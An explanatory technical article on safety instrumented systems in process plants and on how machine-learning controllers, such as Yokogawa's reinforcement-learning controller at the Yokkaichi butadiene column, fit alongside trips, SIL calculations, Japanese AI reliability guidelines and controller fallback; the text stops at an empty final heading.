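# Machine-learning controllers and safety instrumented systems in process plants: overrides, safe states and proof

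## How a process plant is controlled and how it is tripped

Refineries, chemical works and gas plants move flammable or toxic material under pressure through vessels and pipes for months or years at a time. Most of them have two automatic systems. The basic process control system (BPCS) keeps pressures, temperatures, levels and flows near the values the operators want. The safety instrumented system (SIS) rarely acts, but when a measurement crosses a set limit it shuts down part of the plant, which engineers call a trip. Until recently, people wrote the rules the BPCS uses to move its valves. Some companies have begun to give part of that job to controllers whose rules come from machine learning, with the SIS as a backup if the process becomes unsafe. How far they can rely on that backup depends on the SIS's components and on how engineers work out the reliability they claim for it.

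This example uses a single pressure vessel with invented figures. Gas from a 30 bar supply enters the vessel through an inlet pipe and leaves through an outlet pipe to the next unit. The vessel normally runs at 12 bar. Its design pressure is 20 bar, so the supply could burst it if gas kept entering and could not leave.

### The control loop

A pressure transmitter on the vessel converts the pressure into an electrical signal. A controller compares the signal with the setpoint, the value the operator has asked for, and calculates how far to open the control valve in the outlet pipe. If the pressure drifts up to 12.4 bar, the valve opens a little further, gas leaves faster, and the pressure comes back down. The cycle repeats every second or so.

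The usual rule for working out the valve position is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The valve opening is u, and e is the error, in this case the measured pressure minus the setpoint. The first term reacts to the present error. The second grows as long as an error persists, so it removes small offsets that the first would leave. The third reacts to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the loop by choosing the three constants. Vendors implement the formula in different ways, and a 2023 technical report from ISA, the International Society of Automation (TR5.9), documents the common variants and how to measure their performance.

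A large plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. The BPCS runs all of them, usually on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of industrial controllers with screens in a control room. It also raises alarms and lets an operator change a setpoint or move a valve by hand.

### The trip

Suppose the outlet control valve sticks shut. The controller signals it to open, but it does not move, and gas keeps arriving. At 14 bar the BPCS sounds an alarm. If nobody manages to stop the pressure rising, the trip begins at 16 bar.

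A second transmitter, which belongs to the SIS, has also been measuring the pressure. It feeds a logic solver, a computer built for safety duty, which compares the reading with the trip limit of 16 bar. When the reading passes the limit, the logic solver cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which then vents the compressed air holding open a shutoff valve in the inlet pipe. A spring closes the shutoff valve. The sequence takes a few seconds. With the supply cut off, the pressure stops rising, and the vessel is in the safe state the designers defined for this hazard. Designers favour the spring because it also closes the valve if the power or air supply fails.

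The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of the process-industry standard IEC 61511 divides every safety function into sensors that measure the deviation, a logic solver that executes the logic, and final elements, such as valves or pumps, that bring the process to a safe state (IEC, 2018). One complete chain is a safety instrumented function (SIF), such as "close the inlet valve on high pressure", and a typical safety instrumented system (SIS) contains many. According to the conference paper *Functional safety* (2016), a SIF differs from an ordinary interlock in that it responds to a specific, defined hazard with a specific action and provides a defined degree of risk reduction.

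Under the current text of Part 1 of the standard (IEC, 2017), the SIS includes every device needed to carry out the function, from sensor to final element, although people in a plant often use the term to mean only the logic solver in its cabinet. If the shutoff valve has seized, the SIF has failed even if the logic solver works perfectly.

### How reliable a trip has to be

A trip can fail without anyone noticing. A shutoff valve that normally stands open can corrode in that position, and nothing looks wrong until it has to close, perhaps months later. Engineers therefore describe a SIF by its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). A demand occurs when the process reaches the point where the SIF must act, and PFDavg is the probability, averaged over time, that the SIF fails to do so.

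IEC 61511 sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For low-demand operation, meaning no more than one demand a year, the bands are these:

| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor (1/PFDavg) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
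| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Each step up in safety integrity level (SIL) lowers the permitted probability of failure on demand by a factor of ten. For functions that act more often, or continuously, the standard instead limits how frequently they may fail dangerously. The standard does not apply below SIL 1.

For a single channel (one sensor, one logic solver, one valve, no spares) a short approximation gives the figure:

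PFDavg = λ·T/2

λ is the hourly rate of dangerous undetected failures, which would prevent the trip and which no diagnostic reveals. T is the interval between proof tests, in which technicians exercise the function to check that it still works. Just after a good test, the probability that the channel has failed is zero. After t hours it is about λt, as long as λt is small. It rises linearly to about λT just before the next test, so its average over the interval is λT/2.

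For the vessel, let λ be 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one such failure in about 57 years, and let technicians test once a year, every 8,760 hours. Then

PFDavg = (2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 = 0.0088

The result is in the SIL 2 band, near its weak end, with a risk reduction factor of about 114. The formula slightly overestimates the probability of failure on demand here (the exact exponential gives 0.0087), but the difference does not matter in practice.

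The test interval matters as much as the hardware. If the plant tests every two years instead of every year, the same transmitter, logic solver and valve have a PFDavg of 0.0175, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The drop occurs when the interval reaches 10,000 hours, so an annual test that is a little over seven weeks late is enough to cause it.

A safety function needs more than a PFDavg in the right band to achieve its SIL. The formula covers random hardware failures and assumes that each proof test finds every fault. *Functional safety* separates these random failures from systematic ones, which come from errors in design, implementation, operation or maintenance. If an engineer has entered the trip limit as 26 bar instead of 16, the function will fail on every demand, and the failure rate λ does not account for this error. Part 1 therefore also requires a minimum hardware fault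 tolerance for each SIL, as well as measures and techniques against systematic error. Software failures are all systematic, since code does not wear out. This is one reason why the failure rates in hardware tables have no obvious counterpart for a trained model.

### Layers of protection

The SIF is one barrier among several. Both IEC texts start from the principle that an inherently safe process is the best protection. If the designers had built the vessel to withstand the full 30 bar of the supply, a blocked outlet could not burst it and it would not need a high-pressure trip. Where that is impractical or too expensive, engineers add protection layers. For this vessel, they are the BPCS, which controls the pressure during normal operation; the alarm at 14 bar and the operator's response to it; the SIF at 16 bar; and a relief valve, a spring-loaded mechanical device that opens at 20 bar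 and lets gas out to a flare. Gas detectors, firefighting and evacuation help only after the vessel has leaked.

The required SIL comes out of a calculation over these layers. Suppose the outlet valve sticks shut once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. Without the SIF the vessel would burst with a frequency of

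0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one such event in a million years, the SIF has to supply the missing factor of 100, which means a PFDavg of 0.01 or less. The function worked out above brings the frequency to 8.8×10⁻⁷ per year and passes with little to spare. On a two-year test interval it would not pass.

The figures can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If one blocked sensing line feeds both the alarm and the trip, the factors for the operator and the SIF shrink together, and the true frequency is far higher than the product. IEC 61511 has a separate clause on such common-cause and dependent failures, and the second edition of Part 1 expanded the requirements for treating the BPCS as a protection layer. The alarm and any simple interlock in the BPCS belong to a weaker class, which now has its own ISA standard, ANSI/ISA-84.91.03-2025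 on low-integrity protection layers.

### The safety life cycle

IEC 61511 organizes the work on a SIS as a life cycle and covers each phase in one or two clauses of Part 1. The first phase is a hazard and risk assessment, in which a team goes through the vessel line by line and records what could go wrong, such as "outlet blocked, pressure exceeds design". The next phase is allocation, the calculation just shown, in which the team decides how much risk reduction each layer must provide.

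The results go into the safety requirements specification. For the vessel, it would state that the SIF closes the inlet valve when the pressure rises to 16 bar, and that the required level is SIL 2. It would also give the safe state, the number of seconds the SIF may take, how often technicians must test it, and what should happen when the transmitter develops a fault. Designers choose hardware and write the application program to meet the specification. After installation, a validation team checks the finished function against it, ideally by driving the real signal past the limit and watching the real valve close.

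Operation and maintenance follow and last for decades, during which the actual running of the plant tests the estimates made in the early phases. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a heater in a small refinery. The hazard team assumed, based on past experience and planned maintenance, that a demand on the low fuel gas pressure trip would occur about once every 30 years. The article raises the question of how anyone would know whether this assumption is correct now or will be in ten years.

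After any modification, the work returns to the earliest phase that the modification affects. Replacing the PID loop on the outlet valve with a learned controller does not change the SIS, but the once-in-ten-years figure described the old loop, so the assessment that used it needs to be reviewed. Planning, verification and management continue through all the phases. Functional safety assessments take place at five points: after the specification, after the design, before the hazard is present, after some operating experience, and after a modification.

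### The standards and their status in late 2026

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Device manufacturers follow IEC 61508, while those who design, integrate and use a SIS follow IEC 61511. IEC 61511 also covers application programs written in restricted languages, such as the function blocks of a logic solver. Developers who write embedded software or use a general-purpose programming language must follow Part 3 of IEC 61508.

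Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *New IEC 61511 requirements* notes that only Part 1 of IEC 61511 contains requirements; Part 2 (guidelines for applying Part 1) and Part 3 (methods for determining the SIL) are informative. Part 1 has about 80 pages and Part 2 about 203. Part 0 is the overview already cited, and Part 4, which IEC (2020) issued as a technical report, explains why Part 1 changed between its editions. The series is not itself law, and national regulations take precedence where they exist. However, according to the catalogue summary of CENELEC's *CLC IEC/TR 61511-0:2019* (2019), the European adoption of Part 0, the series is widely recognized as good engineering practice and is increasingly used in regulation.

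The current edition of IEC 61511-1 is the second, published in 2016 and amended in 2017. The United States has adopted it as ANSI/ISA-61511-1-2018. IEC (2026) sells the existing documents as a pack called "IEC 61511:2026", which is not a new edition despite its name.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from April 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and *Standards Development*, a page from the British industry body The 61508 Association, gives an expected publication date of early 2027. IEC (2026) lists among the changes a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence, which the new edition treats as a class of software technology. Part 1 does not contain a set of rules for learned components. It keeps the related requirements within the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance. The IEC list names particular clauses for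 human factors and security but none for AI.

The ISA-TR84 reports are guidance from ISA84, the American committee that, by the account of ISA (2020), completed the first version of the process-sector standard in 1996. They help engineers to apply IEC 61511 and add no obligations. The scope statement of ISA's *Guidance on the Identification of Safety Instrumented Functions* (2009) puts this flatly: the report "does not contain any mandatory requirements". ISA currently lists the following:

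| Report | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TR84.00.02 | 2022 | Verifying that a SIF reaches its SIL, including failure calculations and spurious trips |
| TR84.00.03 | 2023 | Inspection, testing and maintenance of the SIS |
| TR84.00.04, Part 1 | 2020 | Implementing IEC 61511-1 |
| TR84.00.04, Part 2 | 2005 | A worked example, on the older 2004 version of the standard |
| TR84.00.05 | 2009 | Identifying SIFs in burner management systems |
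| TR84.00.07 | 2018 | Effectiveness of fire and gas detection |
| TR84.00.08 | 2017 | Wireless sensors in protection layers outside the SIS |
| TR84.00.09, Part 1 | 2024 | Cybersecurity in the safety life cycle |

TR84.00.04 is probably the most useful of these for learned controllers. Its annexes cover the separation of the BPCS from the SIS, operator-initiated functions, and manual shutdown. TR84.00.03 also matters, because the contents list of its previous edition, ISA's *Automation Asset Integrity of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2019), includes sections on bypass strategies, procedures for safe bypassing, and the effect of incomplete proof tests. ISA has no TR84 report devoted to machine learning.

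### What a learned controller is

Model predictive control (MPC), which refineries have used for decades, chooses valve moves by forecasting their effects, whereas a PID loop reacts to a single error. An engineer supplies a model of the process, usually fitted to data from plant tests. At each step the software uses the model to forecast pressure over, say, the next ten minutes for different sequences of valve moves. It picks the sequence that keeps the pressure closest to the setpoint without excessive valve movement, subject to written limits such as "pressure below 14 bar". It then makes only the first move, takes a new measurement, and solves the problem again. MPC can handle many valves and measurements together, and it often sends setpoints to PID loops rather than moving valves itself.

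A learned controller chooses actions using a rule produced by machine learning. For the vessel, it might be a neural network that takes in the pressure, inlet flow, gas temperature and their recent history, and outputs a valve position. It is often trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries valve moves on a simulator, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to make high-scoring moves more likely. The engineer defines the reward and chooses the inputs and training conditions, but nobody writes the rule itself.

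Machine-learning control and model predictive control (MPC) are not sharply distinct, because MPC also uses data. In MPC, the data determine the model, but an engineer still writes down the objective and the limits. Some designs use a neural network as the MPC model, so the forecast is learned but the choice of action is not.

For safety work, the controllers differ mainly in what an engineer can inspect. An engineer can use a PID controller's formula and three constants to calculate how it will respond to any sequence of pressures. In MPC, the 14 bar limit is an explicit constraint, which the software keeps to as long as the model is accurate and a solution exists. In a learned controller, the limit may have been only a penalty during training, and no particular weight in the network corresponds to it. An engineer can test how the controller behaves near 14 bar but cannot work it out from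 the weights, and the tests are least informative about conditions that were rare in training, which tend to be the ones that precede a trip. This does not make a learned controller worse at holding 12 bar in normal operation. Badly tuned PID loops oscillate, and MPC with an outdated model can push a plant the wrong way. Whichever controller is running, the separate transmitter, logic solver and inlet valve will shut off the gas at 16 bar, provided they are working and the controller cannot affect them.

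## Where a learned controller can sit in a plant

How a learned controller can affect the vessel depends on where its output goes. The same trained network could display a number to an operator, change the setpoint of the pressure loop, move the outlet valve, or contribute to the decision to trip. In each case, something different stands between a wrong output and a disturbed process.

In the advisory position, the network calculates that the outlet valve should be 46% open, and a screen displays the figure. An operator who agrees types it into the DCS, so a bad recommendation has no effect until somebody accepts it.

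In the setpoint position, the network changes the setpoint and the PID loop still moves the valve. Suppose an engineer configures the DCS to reject any pressure setpoint outside 11 to 13 bar. A working loop will then settle at 13 bar at most, below the alarm at 14 bar, however bad the network's output is. Staff at many plants know this arrangement from MPC. The protection still depends on the loop working, and a setpoint that keeps jumping up and down within the permitted range can upset the next unit.

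In direct control, the network's output is the valve opening, which control engineers call a manipulated variable, with no PID loop in between. If the output falls to zero, the valve closes and the pressure climbs past 14 and 16 bar, just as it did when the valve stuck. The controller is therefore another possible cause of the event the SIF is meant to stop. An engineer can limit valve openings too, but a fixed limit protects less than a limit on the setpoint, because an opening of 20% may be ample when little gas is entering the vessel and far too small when a lot is.

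A network inside the safety instrumented function (SIF) might estimate the pressure in place of the SIS transmitter, or determine when the inlet valve should close. An error there can prevent the trip, whereas a working SIF will still trip the process if a network outside it creates a demand through wrong advice, setpoints or valve openings.

### What people mean by AI in safety systems

The phrase "AI in safety systems" usually refers to AI outside the trip function. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives two examples of safety systems that incorporate AI, neither of which performs a trip. One detects slight abnormalities in sensor data, and the other optimizes the operation of distillation equipment.

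The Council's companion document, *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), describes seven development projects at Japanese companies. The software predicts pipe wall thickness, grades corrosion from photographs, assesses whether a catalyst has deteriorated, looks for early signs of abnormality (two projects), or works out better operating parameters (two projects). In six of the projects, the result goes to a maintenance engineer or an operator, who decides what to do. In the seventh, by ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, the operating parameters go straight to the plant. "Operating parameters" could mean setpoints or valve openings, so the project belongs in one of those two positions. The diagrams for all seven projects show the interlocks, alarms or shutdown system as a separate system with its own inputs. The developers of the catalyst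 project set performance targets but left the safety targets blank.

The larger deployments described below fit the same pattern as these seven projects from 2021, which are not a survey of the industry. The Council's terms can mislead. It calls a system that contains a learned component a "safety-related system", and it calls interlocks and shutdown systems without one "safety-related systems independent of the ML based system".

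### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Probably the best-documented learned controller that directly controls valves runs part of a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied it. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. JSR Corporation owned the plant when the project began in August 2020 and sold the business to ENEOS in April 2022. The owner is now called ENEOS Materials.

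Operators used two valves to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. Changes in the weather kept disturbing the balance, and neither the DCS nor advanced process control (APC, a family of methods that includes MPC) handled this well enough. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura said the company had looked for a problem of this kind and did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked.

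The controller comes from a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learned by trying out valve moves on a dynamic simulator, which the team built from plant data, rather than on the real column. Engineers then checked the controller against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

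For the next six months the controller only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team then let the controller move the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. By Sakura's account, it ran for all 840 hours without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2022) said this confirmed that reinforcement learning can safely control a real plant, but 35 days on one column is not enough evidence for such a broad conclusion.

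There was "no manual takeover" in that nobody switched the controller off, but some operators wanted to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now say they are comfortable with it and learn from some of its moves.

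The controller returned to service after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Over the following year it handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura said it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. It keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff would like to reduce that to about 2%.

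The companies' accounts seem to conflict on whether the same model ran throughout. In announcing the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. Its later account of the project describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. The statements could both be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Anyone counting the operating hours as evidence about a particular model would need to know whether the model was replaced.

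The best-known result is a steam saving of about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the plant's total steam consumption.

All these figures come from the companies. Yokogawa supported the production of the Control Global article, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's users' conference. The claim that the 35-day run was a world first is based on a Yokogawa market survey. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a company that still uses a controller after four years presumably finds it worthwhile. But the accounts don't include the number of alarms or trips, or how often the limits around the controller had to restrain it, which a safety engineer would ask for first.

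People wrote those limits, which constrained what the AI could do. The DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time and return to conventional DCS operation. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, also says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the project kept the existing interlocks and integrated the AI into the DCS. In conventional operation, operators had adjusted these two valves by hand every 15 minutes, so the fallback works only if operators can still do that.

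### How the Japanese guidelines set the level

Tanoguchi also said that Yokogawa had used the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability to check the model. Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the test for Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering for the plant's owner, had worked together on the committee that drew up the guidelines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, one of the three ministries behind the guidelines, subsidized the test.

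The Liaison Council divides an installation into four parts:

- The learned component takes in data and produces an output.
- An external safety mechanism monitors that output and limits or overwrites it, for example when it leaves a set range or contradicts another system. It has to be something that engineers can assess by the established methods of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, which in practice means conventional software or hardware.
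- An independent safety-related system, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment in a safe state regardless of what the learned component receives, calculates or sends out.
- People may confirm the output before it takes effect, use it as one piece of information among others, or have no part in the decision.

On the vessel, a limiter that stops the controller from closing the outlet valve below 20% would be an external safety mechanism, because it acts on the controller's output. A later section covers such limits, called safety filters. The SIF at 16 bar is an independent safety-related system, because it measures the vessel itself.

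These parts determine whether the learned component must meet AI Safety Level (AISL) 1, 0.2, 0.1 or 0. AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1. The three lower levels subdivide the single category "no SIL", for which the functional safety standards set no special requirements. The Council kept the subdivision because machine learning, unlike conventional software, has no established quality controls.

The assessor first decides whether the safety-related systems as a whole need a new SIL assessment. They normally do if the equipment comes under the functional safety standards. The assessor can skip this step if a conventional risk assessment has already confirmed that the plant is safe, or if independent systems of verified reliability keep it safe whatever the learned component gets wrong. In that case the level comes from a table, given here in simplified form:

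| Worst result of a wrong output | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms it first | Output is only information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs medical care, or damage of 10 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
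| As above, but the people at risk can easily avoid harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An external safety mechanism lowers the level by one step, for instance from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers designed it based on a SIL assessment and it runs all the time.

Where the table calls for a SIL assessment, the team works out what SIL the learned component would have to carry. If the answer is SIL 1, the component's AISL is 1. If the component carries no SIL, its AISL comes from the table, or is 0.2 where the table gives no number. The guidelines do not allow a learned component to carry SIL 2 or above, so if the answer is that high, the team has to change the design, for example by adding an independent safety system or giving people a larger role. The Council based this ban on the state of international discussion in March 2021 and said it would update future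 editions as the discussion moved on.

The AISL then determines how much work the developers must do. Levels 0.1, 0.2 and 1 have increasingly strict requirements under eight headings, including the coverage of the training data, the stability of the trained model and the maintenance of quality in service. A separate scale for performance can raise the requirements further. This procedure controls how developers build and test the component. It does not produce a failure probability that an engineer could compare with a PFDavg, and the Council warns that reaching AISL 1 does not by itself qualify a component for use at SIL 1. Following the guidelines also does not establish conformity with IEC 61511-1.

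Suppose a learned controller moves the vessel's outlet valve directly. A burst vessel could kill someone, which puts the case in the top row, where every column calls for a SIL assessment. However, the assessor may count independent safety systems when choosing the row, if engineers have confirmed their reliability under the functional safety standards. If the assessor counts the trip and the relief valve, they might conclude that a wrong output will injure nobody and cause negligible damage. The case then drops to the bottom row, and the level is 0.

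The requirements on the controller can therefore depend almost entirely on how independent and reliable the trip is. This is reasonable up to a point, since the trip is the part that engineers know how to verify. But the vessel's SIF still fails about once in 114 demands, and the table does not account for how often the controller will create a demand. The Council deliberately simplified by treating every misjudgment as highly probable. This is cautious in the upper rows but makes no difference in the bottom row, where the level is 0 whether the controller causes one demand in ten years or one a month.

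### The butadiene project under the guidelines

The Council's practical examples include a distillation project by JSR and Yokogawa, evidently the Yokkaichi one at an earlier stage. In March 2021 the controller still only recommended values, and the operator judged each one from experience and decided how to run the plant. The developers had trained the controller on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real equipment. Their safety targets were to keep its output within a range that matched the equipment's safe operating specifications and to keep its accuracy above a set level.

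The summary of the examples gives no AISL for this project, but the table shows the possible levels. The middle column applies because an operator confirmed every value. If the interlocks ruled out injury and significant damage, the level was 0. If a bad valve setting could still have caused a few million yen of damage, the level was 0.2, or 0.1 with a qualifying external safety mechanism.

In January 2022 the controller began to move the valves itself, so the left-hand column of the table applied. In the harmless case the level stays at 0. In the case with a few million yen at stake, the table requires a SIL assessment instead of giving a level. Removing the operator's confirmation changes what the guidelines require, even if the network's weights are unchanged.

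These examples come from the second edition of the guidelines, which appears to be the latest. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the first edition came out in November 2020, and the second clarified how the method relates to conventional hazard studies and added the examples and a set of questions and answers. The underlying scheme comes from a general guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). That guideline has since reached a third edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2022), but the plant guidelines are still based on the first. In *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues base a draft for nuclear plants on the plant guidelines, with a modified method for the simple risk assessment.

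### Deployment by late 2026

Yokogawa began selling FKDPP in February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers that sit close to the equipment. Tanoguchi saw many opportunities to use it. He had no survey data, but thought many customers would say that around 50% to 70% of their control points run without manual intervention.

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that it and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had commissioned several learned controllers, which it calls "autonomous control AI agents", at a major gas facility. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) identifies the site as Fadhili, where several coordinated agents run the unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from the raw gas. It reports early savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation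 still to come. Le Fil IA is a French news site that publishes software-written articles without human review, so these details need more caution than Yokogawa's own announcement.

Unlike Yokkaichi, Fadhili has several learned controllers acting on one unit. This matters for safety because each controller responds to a process that the others are also changing, so testing one alone may miss their combined effect. Under the Japanese guidelines, assessors evaluate each learned component separately, so any hazard from the interaction would have to be found in the ordinary hazard study.

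Honeywell's AI product for the control room of Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi, followed in June 2026. A product described as being for the control room may only advise the operators, or it may send setpoints and valve openings to the plant while they watch, and a hazard team has to find out which.

In November 2026 learned control became part of a mainstream DCS. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November, whose standard functions include AI control and AI estimation. According to Le Fil IA, AI control runs as a block inside the field control station, which also executes the ordinary loops. The block calculates its commands from a model trained with FKDPP, and operators monitor it from their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop. AI estimation runs on a separate station. It infers a concentration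 or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each measurement contributed. The estimate only provides information unless someone connects it to a loop or a trip.

A plant with the new version of CENTUM no longer needs a separate integration project to connect a learned controller to its valves. Each plant that uses the new block still needs a simulator of its own process, a model trained on that simulator, and an evaluation before start-up. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but we can't infer from that total how many plants will use the block.

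European law may classify such a block by the harm its failure could cause. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026, a system that only optimizes or automates a process is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemicals or refining. For a block that moves valves, the classification would depend on each site's risk analysis.

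## The safe state of the process and the fallback of the controller

If the learned controller on the vessel's outlet valve performs badly, an operator can switch it off and let a PID loop move the valve instead, which is called a fallback. If the pressure reaches 16 bar anyway, the SIF shuts off the gas and takes the vessel to its safe state. Gas still enters the vessel after a fallback, so whether the vessel is safe depends on the pressure at that moment and on how well the PID loop controls it, although people sometimes use "going to a safe state" for both actions.

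### What counts as a safe state

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 defined the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state* and a Schneider Electric product manual use the same wording. The definition refers to the process, so "shutoff valve closed" is not in itself a safe state. For the vessel, the safe state would be something like "no gas entering, pressure below 20 bar and not rising", which a closed valve does not achieve if it leaks.

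The definition is too general to design from, so the safety requirements specification has to define the safe state separately for each SIF. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, recommends recording it in the plant's list of SIFs, in the description of the function and among its outputs, and warns that this is much harder than it sounds. The safe state of the vessel, for example, depends on the hazard. If the outlet is blocked, closing the inlet prevents a burst. If a fire is burning under the vessel, closing the inlet may leave gas trapped behind a wall that the heat is weakening, so the safe state is an empty vessel. Venting one vessel to the flare is safe, but venting ten at once may exceed the flare's capacity. The specification therefore also has to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous when they occur together.

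According to Kenexis, the specification must also give the action that achieves or maintains a safe state when the SIS detects a fault in itself. For example, if the vessel's pressure transmitter fails, the logic solver cannot determine from it whether the pressure is high. The specified action might be an immediate trip, or permission to run for eight hours on a second transmitter while technicians repair the first. The specification also covers whether the SIF trips by cutting power or by applying it, and how operators reset it.

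### De-energizing, latching and reset

The vessel's SIF trips by cutting the current to a solenoid, an arrangement called de-energize-to-trip. The drawback is that a broken wire, a blown fuse or a loss of instrument air also shuts down a healthy process. Some functions, such as a water deluge, must be energize-to-trip instead, so that a blown fuse doesn't flood the unit. Designers monitor the deluge's wiring and give it backup power, because a dead circuit would otherwise go unnoticed until a fire. De-energizing also helps only if every valve moves to its safe position when it loses power. The cooling-water valve on a hot reactor, for example, should spring open.

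Once the inlet has closed, gas leaves through any open outlet and the pressure soon drops below 16 bar. If the logic solver only compared the reading with the limit, it would reopen the inlet, and the vessel would cycle between filling and tripping with the original fault still present. Designers therefore latch the trip, so the inlet stays shut until somebody deliberately resets the function. A well-designed reset has no effect while the pressure is above the limit, and it only permits the valve to open; a separate command is needed to open it. The section on overrides covers who may reset a trip.

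Meanwhile the outlet controller is still running. It usually responds to a low and falling pressure by closing the outlet. When an operator resets the trip and opens the inlet, gas flows into a vessel whose outlet is closed. PID loops also close the outlet, because the integral term keeps moving while the valve cannot bring the pressure back. The usual remedy is to have the trip signal the BPCS to put the loop in manual with the outlet at a preset opening. The same signal can switch off a learned controller, whose training may not have included a tripped vessel.

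### Falling back to PID or manual control

| | Fallback | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The source of the valve command | The state of the process |
| Where it happens | BPCS | SIS |
| Typical cause | Bad input, unfamiliar conditions, an operator's decision | A measurement crosses the trip limit |
| Afterwards | The process keeps running | That part of the process stays shut down until reset |

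A plant can have a safe state for its process without a fallback for its controller, and vice versa. At Yokkaichi, the controller's fallback is for operators to go back to moving two valves by hand while the column keeps running.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries. It advises owners of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance and safety limits. It also recommends adding the AI's failure states, and instructions for replacing it, to the existing functional safety procedures. The aim is for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. This suits a fallback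 but not a trip, which disrupts operations on purpose.

### Bumpless transfer

A fallback should not make the valve jump, so engineers design a bumpless transfer. While the learned controller is moving the valve, the PID loop runs in the background in tracking mode. Leaving out the derivative term, its output is u = Kp·e + I, where I is the accumulated integral term. At every cycle the DCS sets

I = (actual valve opening) − Kp·e

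so that the loop's output always equals the present opening. Suppose the valve is 46% open, the pressure is 12.4 bar, the setpoint is 12 bar and Kp is 10% per bar. The proportional term is 4%, so the DCS sets I to 42%. If the PID loop takes over now, it starts at 46% and moves smoothly from there. If the loop had kept an old integral value of 30%, the valve would have jumped to 34% and pushed the pressure up.

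A learned controller may have no integral term to adjust when it returns to service. One solution is to offset its output by the difference between the actual valve opening and the opening it calculates, then reduce the offset to zero over a few minutes. Another is to train the controller to output changes in valve opening instead of the opening itself. If the controller uses recent history as an input, that history has to contain the actual valve openings, including those the PID loop or the operator chose.

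### When falling back makes things worse

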